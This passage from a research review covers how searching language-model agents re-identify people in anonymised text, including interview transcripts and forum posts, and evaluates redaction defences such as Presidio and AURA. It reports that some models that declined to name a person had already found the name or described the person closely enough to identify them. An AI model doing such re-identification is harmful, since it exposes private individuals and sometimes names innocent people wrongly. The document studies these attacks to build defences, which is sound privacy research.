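| A LinkedIn profile | The same account among 89,000 | 55.2% |
| Comments in Reddit's main film forum | The same person's comments in smaller film forums, among 9,781 users | 8.5% |

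A method adapted from the Netflix study found 0.1% of the Hacker News accounts at the same precision. The language models do better largely because they can use anything a person mentions and don't need a table of ratings.

The film test also shows that small disclosures add up quickly. The attacker found 3.1% of people who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A stripping model normally edits one message at a time, but if a company publishes all of a user's messages under one code number, an attacker can combine the details that remain in each. A test of stripped text should therefore cover a user's whole history.

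### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

The people in the Hacker News test had linked their accounts to their real names, and the researchers removed the links. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which its Claude model had asked professionals how they use AI at work. Unlike the Hacker News users, these professionals had expected privacy, and Anthropic had removed some identifying details before publishing the interviews.

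Tianshi Li of Northeastern University examined 24 interviews in which scientists talked about specific research, and matched six of the interviews to named people. Lermen and colleagues ran an agent on 33 such interviews. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct. For the other two, details in the interview contradicted the named person's academic profile.

In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the attempt to identify interviewees to all 1,250 interviews. An agent gave a confident answer for 124, but in 60 of these it had only found the published dataset. The researchers then repeated the search and accepted a match only if the agent consistently returned the same name. That left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. The rate was higher for scientists than for other workers.

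The participants haven't confirmed the 43 identifications, so nobody can say how many are correct. Even so, 3.4% is probably a better guide to ordinary interviews than the much higher figures from people chosen because they were easy to check. It is also a high rate for a dataset that the publisher had tried to make safe.

### Interviews with known answers

To measure success, Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. A language model wrote each interview from public facts about the person, and reviewers removed direct identifiers. Thirty people who tried to tell these interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time.

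Libnanews' *IA et anonymat* (2026), a Lebanese press report about a test on 822 interviews, almost certainly describes this study. The number of interviews, the university and the use of simulated interviews all match. The 822 interviews are therefore test cases, not interviews with people whose anonymity had failed.

The five best attackers named the right person in 47.0 to 48.3% of the interviews. These figures are generous because an attacker could offer several names. But the models also rated their confidence, and an attacker could have used those ratings to discard bad guesses. Of the answers that the six strongest attackers marked as confident, 89 to 97% were right.

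Three models could name 15 to 28% of the people without searching the web, evidently because they had learned about those people in training. Blocking access to search engines would not have protected them.

Wen and Li then took 143 interviews that at least one attacker had solved and edited them in several ways. The table shows the average success of 12 attackers.

| Protection | Characters changed | Right person named |
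|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Redaction by a trained model | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Plausible false details | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After Presidio masked the interviews, at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of them. The identifying details were mostly ordinary wording, such as a role, a kind of project and a period of time, and there were few names to mask. The false details worked better, but several attackers detected inconsistencies, attributed them to transcription errors and still named the right person.

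Wen and Li had a language model study records of the attacks and mark the phrases that exposed each person. They then used these labels to train a seven-billion-parameter model to find such phrases from the text alone. Before training, the model marked 8.22% of the characters, and only a fifth of what it marked matched the labels. After training, it marked 2.66%, and 77% of what it marked matched. Developers often use attackers to produce a training reward, and these results suggest that an attacker that searches can also supply good labels. However, the researchers didn't measure how useful the redacted interviews were, and the model removed about six times as much text as Presidio did.

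### A defence against attackers that search

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (May 2026), from the same group at Northeastern, describes a method called AURA. AURA searches the web only once, at the start, to find which kinds of detail make the person traceable, because searching for every draft would be slow and expensive. For a scientist, these details might include their research area and the software they use. AURA adds them to a list of eight standard traits, such as age, location and occupation. A language model then edits the text until it can no longer infer anything on the list, and AURA marks every phrase that has changed.

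The rest of the text goes back to its original wording. AURA writes several sets of replacements for the marked phrases, checks each version for leaks and lost meaning, and chooses the most private one. If versions tie on privacy, it chooses the most useful of them.

The researchers tested AURA on the 53 Anthropic interviews in which an earlier attack had found good evidence for a particular person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. Usefulness is the share of "utility units" that survive. Each unit pairs a fact about the interviewee with something they said about AI, and it survives only if a reader can recover both. The table shows how many of the 53 people each attacker still identified.

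| Method | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Units kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 27 | 40 | 95.6% |
| One detailed instruction | 24 | 23 | 33 | 96.5% |
| One short instruction | 12 | 11 | 18 | 87.0% |
| Adversarial loop | 11 | 10 | 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight traits only (GPT-4.1) | 8 | 10 | 14 | 72.7% |
| AURA, full list (GPT-4.1) | 4 | 0 | 6 | 72.0% |
| AURA, full list (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) | 2 | 2 | 7 | 76.1% |

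The attackers identified between 0 and 7 of the 53 across all the versions of AURA that adapt the list to the person. With the full list, the stripped text kept 70 to 75% of the facts about who the interviewee is and 96 to 98% of the facts about how people use AI. This tradeoff works well for a study of attitudes to AI but poorly for a study of how those attitudes differ between professions.

The detailed instruction, which was to make small, local edits and keep the rest intact, protected privacy less well than the short one. The model left in much of what identified people. Training a model on example outputs written with the same priority would probably have the same effect.

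The researchers also tried DP-MLM, which replaces words at random to provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the output can reveal about the original words. At its strictest setting, the attackers identified nobody and no utility units survived. At its loosest, they identified 4 to 10 people and 59.3% of the units survived, both worse than AURA's results. But AURA offers no mathematical guarantee.

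Its results also depend on the attacker. Moving from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 mini raised the number of identifications from 26 to 40 for Presidio and from 2 to 7 for the Qwen version of AURA. With only 53 interviews, 7 identifications are compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 25%, and even 0 is compatible with a rate of almost 7%. Some of the apparent protection may also be luck, because the researchers chose interviews on which an attack had succeeded, and a second attempt can fail even on the same unedited text.

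### Hidden traits, identifiable person

The AURA results include a direct test of whether hiding personal traits is enough to prevent identification. Hiding eight traits left between 3 and 14 people identifiable across three models. The adversarial loop, which hides the same eight traits, left 10 to 12. Also hiding the details that a search had shown to be revealing cut the number to 7 at most.

Imagine that the doctor has hidden all eight traits but adds one sentence to her forum post:

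> He also says the 300 accordions I lent to the museum last spring are a fire risk.

An attacker model could fail to guess her age, sex, job, town or income from this text, but anyone who searches for the exhibition may find a newspaper article that names her as the lender of the accordions. Lending accordions isn't on any list of traits to test for, and it reveals almost nothing else about her. It identifies her only because someone else has published the same fact with her name.

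A low score on attribute inference shows that a particular model couldn't guess particular traits, but a search might still identify the writer. A text can also reveal traits without identifying its writer. Knowing that the writer is a doctor in Norway, for example, still leaves 30,000 people. Attribute inference matters when the reader already knows who wrote the text, but a developer who wants to call a text anonymous also needs to test whether the writer can be identified.

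### Reasons to doubt the attacks

One objection is that many matches are guesses that nobody can confirm. Much depends on how many of the people an attacker searches for can be found at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this, which in simpler notation is:

> precision = π*t* / (π*t* + π*m* + (1 − π)*u*)

Here π is the share of people who have a match among the candidates. The attacker links a share *t* of them to the correct person and a share *m* to the wrong person. It also links a share *u* of the people who have no match to someone.

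Suppose *t* is 50%, *m* is 2% and *u* is 3%. If everyone has a match, precision is 96%. If only one person in 100 does, precision drops to 14%, which means six out of seven names are wrong. In most of Lermen and colleagues' experiments everyone had a match, so the headline figures come from the easiest case.

The researchers also estimated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a careful attacker could still reach 9% recall at 90% precision. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on the test having produced no false matches among about 5,000 people without a match. A single false match would have lowered the estimated precision to below 5%. Even with none in 5,000, the true rate of false matches could be 0.06%, which would put precision at about 1.5%.

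So mass attacks on ordinary users may produce far more wrong names than the published figures suggest. Those mistakes can harm the people named. When an agent in Wen and Li's study had the right person in its search results but chose someone else, it usually named a specific innocent person. An attacker with a single target can also check a match by other means, such as asking someone who knows the target.

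The test subjects are a second reason for doubt, because people who link their accounts to LinkedIn or introduce themselves on Reddit have left more traces than most. In the Wen and Li study, the attackers confidently and correctly named 51% of professors on average, but only 6% of actors. A professor's publications are easy to search and point to one person, while an actor shares each credit with a whole cast. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall is probably higher than it would be for typical users. Nobody knows by how much, because researchers can't check whether they have correctly identified the people who hide best.

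Tracing text to a person no longer takes much money or time. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 per profile for work that might take a human investigator hours. In Wen and Li's study, the fastest of the five best attackers averaged 41 seconds per interview.

Attackers also don't need an AI company's cooperation, because two of the five models best at identifying people were open models that anyone can run. Telling the models to protect privacy cut their average success from 75.1% to 21.6%, and two of them stopped naming the right person altogether, but an attacker can leave that instruction out. Many of the models that declined to give a name had already found it, or went on to describe the person in enough detail to make them easy to find.

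Some kinds of text seem safer. Maier and colleagues conclude from their German hospital letters that replacing identifiers in clinical text "has become very safe" if enough detectors look for them. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which even the best models struggled to name people in anonymized court decisions. This fits the pattern with professors and actors, because most patients' treatment doesn't appear on any public website. But the attacks on the hospital letters didn't use a search engine, and they can't show what a relative or a nurse would recognise. A patient whose accident was in the local paper is also probably easier to identify than one with a routine hernia.

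### Published text and later attackers

A test measures the risk from attackers that exist at the time, and stronger ones can appear quickly. In Wen and Li's study, GPT-4.1 mini, released in April 2025, named the right person in 26.6% of the 143 interviews after Presidio had masked them. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, did so in 79.0% at its highest reasoning setting. Part of the gap is due to size, since the older model was small even when it was new. But the masked text was the same, so a publisher who had tested it only with the older model would have badly underestimated the risk fifteen months later.

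The public record also grows. A newspaper may write about the accordions next year, or a hospital may put its old staff lists online, and either would provide a match for a text that had none when it was released.

This matters more for a public dataset, which people can attack with any model built later, than for the doctor's question if the chatbot provider deletes it after a month. None of the attackers in these studies is among today's best models, and Wen and Li's test of newer attackers didn't include AURA.

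When a release can't be undone, it makes sense to test with the strongest searching attacker available and then remove more than the test requires. The AURA researchers also recommend using several attackers, because each finds people that the others miss, and telling participants about the remaining risk. If removing more detail would make the text useless, the publisher can keep it on its own servers and let approved researchers work with it there. Similarly, Wen and Li are withholding the transcripts of their 822 interviews and plan to offer a hosted service so that others can test their methods without getting a copy.
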